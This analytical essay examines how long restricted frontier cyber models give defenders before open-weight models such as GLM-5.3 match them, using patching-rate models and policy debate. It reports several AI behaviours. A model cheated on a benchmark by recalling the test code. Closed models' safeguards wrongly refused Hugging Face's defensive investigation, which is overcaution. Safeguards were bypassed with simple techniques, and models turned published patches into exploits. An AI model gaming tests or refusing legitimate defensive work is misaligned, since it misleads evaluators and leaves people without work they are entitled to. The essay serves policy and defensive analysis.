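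Some published estimates of the lag may be too short. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Models can also score higher when they remember the test material. Irregular ran a separate test in which models looked for flaws planted in open-source code. GLM-5.3's memory of the original code contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs that reviewers examined, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Closed models also used their memory of the code, so it is unclear how much this distorts the comparison between open and closed models.

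When deciding whether to release a model, a developer needs to know how long adversaries will take to match the specific capability that worried it. For Claude Mythos Preview, that capability was building exploits. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded in Anthropic's own study, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, that comparable models had "now arrived". GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos Preview. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. About three months before the weights were published, Anthropic had predicted that similar models were 6 to 12 months away.

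Meanwhile, the best closed models kept improving. In December AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over a simulated network with much stronger defences than those AISI had used before. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed to do so in every run. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that no human defenders were watching the network and that a configuration error made the attack easier. Even so, an open-weight model that matches Mythos Preview does not yet match Astra. Each new ability has its own lag before open-weight models catch up, and a developer can't assume that the next lag will be as long as the last.

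### Theft and copying

An adversary might steal a model's weights instead of waiting for an open release, and would then have the full capability at once. If the chance of theft is 5% a month, the chance that the weights are stolen is 19% within four months and 30% within seven. With that risk included, the expected length of a seven-month head start is about six months.

A theft would also be harder for defenders to plan around. A state that stole a model would probably not disclose the theft or share the copy. Criminals would still have to wait for an open release, but hospitals and ministries might be scheduling repairs around the date they expected adversaries to get the capability, unaware that the state already had it.

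Copying a model through its answers takes time and requires access to the model. Outsiders can collect few answers from a model released only to partners but millions from a public one, although classifiers can withhold the dangerous answers. Anthropic's complaints about Chinese laboratories show that companies attempt such copying on a large scale. Laboratories can also catch up through their own training. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. A ban on copying wouldn't have stopped that training, though it might have left Z.ai with a weaker model to start from.

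### What defenders can do with the time

If defenders fix a fraction *r* of the remaining flaws each month, the share still unfixed after *t* months is (1 − *r*)*ᵗ*. At 10% a month, 66% are still unfixed after four months and 48% after seven.

| Fixed each month | Open after 4 months | After 7 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 85% | 75% | 61% |
| 10% | 66% | 48% | 28% |
| 30% | 24% | 8% | 1% |

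Fixing flaws at the fastest rate for four months leaves fewer open than fixing them at 10% a month for a year, so a developer gains more by helping its partners fix flaws three times as fast than by delaying its rivals by eight months. If partners fix flaws at only 4% a month, even a long restriction achieves little.

The calculation assumes a fixed stock of flaws, but programmers keep adding new ones as they write code. Mozilla, which thinks defenders can now catch up and "win, decisively", makes roughly the same assumption in *The zero-days are numbered*. If programmers add five flaws a month for every 100 in the original stock, and defenders fix 10% of the open flaws each month, 83 are open after four months and 74 after seven. The number never falls below 50 unless new code gets safer or repairs get faster.

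### Real patching rates

Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. That is about 14 times its earlier monthly rate. We can't convert this to a percentage for the table because nobody knows how many flaws Firefox had left. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the change to better models and to Mozilla's improved methods of directing them and filtering their output, so access to the model was only part of the reason.

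Firefox has a large paid security team, but many open-source projects are run by volunteers. Open-source projects patched 6% of reported flaws in Glasswing's first six weeks, or roughly 4% a month. That rate is probably an underestimate because many of the reports were recent.

Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reproduces a summary of a study of 13 of the companies with early access. These companies disclosed about 120% more flaws than expected from a comparison group of 267 Chinese technology firms. The increase was about 40% when the comparison group was 26 large firms from outside China. The second comparison seems fairer because Anthropic had chosen large and capable companies, but neither comparison measures how many flaws were repaired.

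A patch protects users only after they install it. Mozilla normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix because some users are slow to update. If installation takes a month on average, a four-month head start gives only three months of useful patching, and 73% of the flaws are still open on users' machines when the head start ends.

Firefox's developers publish a fix in the source code before the update reaches users, and this delay is getting more dangerous because AI models can use the fix to build an exploit. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox patches, and it built working exploits from 8 of them. Open-weight models can now do this too. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) used GLM-5.3 to turn published fixes into exploits for six releases of the browser, at about $1,000 each. An attacker still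 has to get a Firefox user to visit a malicious website, but building the exploit, which used to require a rare specialist, is now cheap.

None of these sources reports how quickly hospitals, utilities or small businesses install patches. That is the most important missing number, because a head start is supposed to protect those organisations.

### Would an open Mythos have been a disaster?

Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, defends his earlier claim that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked as an open-weight model in April (*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, 2026). He argues that GLM-5.3 had reached the same level and had been available for over a month without much visible change. He expects more security incidents, but an acceleration rather than a sudden break. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reports a related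 argument from other sceptics, who say that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several cyber tests and that its launch caused no catastrophe.

Neither argument accounts for the restrictions. GPT-5.5 ran on OpenAI's servers with safeguards. GLM-5.3 had no such protection, but defenders had spent nearly five months before its release using Mythos Preview to fix flaws. A calm September is decent evidence that GLM-5.3 wasn't catastrophic then, but much weaker evidence about what the same ability would have done in April.

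After a calm September, a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures in October affected widely used software, including GitLab. Lambert wrote that he was nervous about his claim, though he largely stood by it. The disclosures show that people are finding more flaws, which could mean either that attackers have more to exploit or that defenders are clearing the backlog. To tell which, analysts would need to count successful attacks on unpatched systems.

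### When safeguards stop the defenders

Restrictions can also slow the defenders they are meant to help. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face's investigators tried to use leading closed models to analyze what the agents had left behind. The models' safeguards wrongly flagged the work as an attack and blocked it. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* names Claude Opus and Fable among the models that refused. The investigators used open-weight models instead, including GLM-5.2, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

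This is a stronger argument against blunt classifiers than against withholding a model. A trusted access programme could have given Hugging Face's investigators access if they had enrolled before the attack. But a company can't wait for someone to review its application during a break-in, and many companies will not have applied in advance. The investigators had a fallback only because somebody had published a capable model they could run themselves.

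Blocked defenders also fix fewer flaws. If stricter vetting lowered the share of remaining flaws fixed each month from 10% to 6%, 78% of the flaws would still be open after four months instead of 66%. The stricter rules would have to extend the head start from four months to nearly seven to get back to 66%.

### The letter on open weights

In July, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models. They acknowledged that such models have "real and distinct risks" but argued that defenders need abilities comparable to attackers', and that openness lets more people find and fix flaws. The Hugging Face case supports their argument about what defenders need.

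Anthropic didn't sign. Days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputed the idea that open weights make safeguards easier to develop, writing, "It seems at least as likely to me that the opposite will be true." Both sides have a commercial interest, since Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on and Anthropic sells access to closed models.

Nobody can undo an open release or monitor what people do with it, which is the best reply to the letter and one that AISI also makes. CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face under a search term for versions with their refusals removed. Attackers may not need to remove GLM-5.3's refusals, because Fasano and colleagues got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts using simple techniques.

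Being able to reverse a decision is most useful when the developer is unsure how dangerous a model is. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model will be badly misused, causing $50 million of damage a month for ten months until defenders adapt. The expected harm of an open release is $50 million. If the developer hosts the model and can withdraw it after one month of misuse, the expected harm is $5 million.

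The permanence of open-weight models also has advantages for defenders. AISI lists as one benefit of these models that no provider can change or discontinue them. In June, the Commerce Department's order cut off Glasswing's partners from Mythos 5 overnight, but nobody could have taken away a model they had downloaded.

The letter opposes a prohibition but doesn't rule out a delay. Z.ai withheld GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it strengthened its controls, and gave selected security partners access first. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this with the standing registration schemes at OpenAI and Anthropic. Defenders who fix 10% of flaws a month would fix only about 5% in two weeks, so such a short delay makes little difference. A delay of several months would do more, but Z.ai would have to let its competitors release their models first.

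American rules do little to lengthen the time before adversaries obtain a capability. According to The Next Web, the White House's voluntary review reportedly didn't cover open-weight models as of August. The review also has no authority over Chinese companies.

### Biology has no patch

A software company can write one fix and send it to millions of computers, but a vaccine has to go through development, trials and manufacture, and then reach people one at a time. If defences against a biological threat improve by 1% a month, 93% of the weakness remains after seven months. A head start with a model is therefore much less useful to biologists than to Mozilla.

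Other obstacles may give defenders more time. A downloaded model can attack a computer network by itself, but someone who wants to build a biological weapon also needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found in December 2025 that models outperformed PhD-level experts at troubleshooting laboratory work. Yet in the 2025 laboratory trial, novices with models were no more likely to finish the core tasks than novices without them. An open-weight release might therefore do less immediate damage in biology than in hacking, and rules on who can buy synthetic DNA would still work after the release.

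The cyber lags in the table aren't a sound basis for predicting when open-weight models will catch up in biology, and AISI warns against using them that way. OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss compared models' biological ability directly, but those models date from 2025.

Each month of restriction lets defenders permanently fix some software flaws. In biology, a month of restriction mostly delays when adversaries get the system's help, so it prevents the attacks that would have happened that month but leaves the later danger about the same.

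### When a delay is worth its cost

In the simplest case, the harm from a release is proportional to the number of flaws still open when adversaries get the capability. If releasing a hacking model today would eventually cause $1 billion of damage and defenders fix 10% of the remaining flaws each month, the first month of delay saves $100 million. The second saves $90 million, because fewer flaws remain, and the seventh saves about $53 million.

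If the restriction costs legitimate users $50 million a month, the developer should keep it for seven months, because an eighth month would save only $48 million. The developer should lift the restriction sooner if adversaries get an equally good model, because it would still cost $50 million a month but no longer give defenders a head start. The developer may still want to keep classifiers on the most dangerous requests, particularly if its own model remains better than the substitute and some adversaries would switch to it.

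At a patching rate of 4%, the first month saves only $40 million, so on these figures the developer shouldn't begin the restriction. The developer could make a delay worthwhile by paying people to write and install patches, or by making the restriction cheaper, for example by blocking only exploit development, which would leave most customers with a useful model.

For biology, the comparison is between the harm a restriction is expected to prevent in a month and the benefits lost in that month. Because defenders make little progress, the harm prevented each month doesn't shrink over time as it does with software. A narrow block on dangerous biology requests could therefore be worth keeping for years if few benefits are lost, but withholding a whole model for that long would be very hard to justify.
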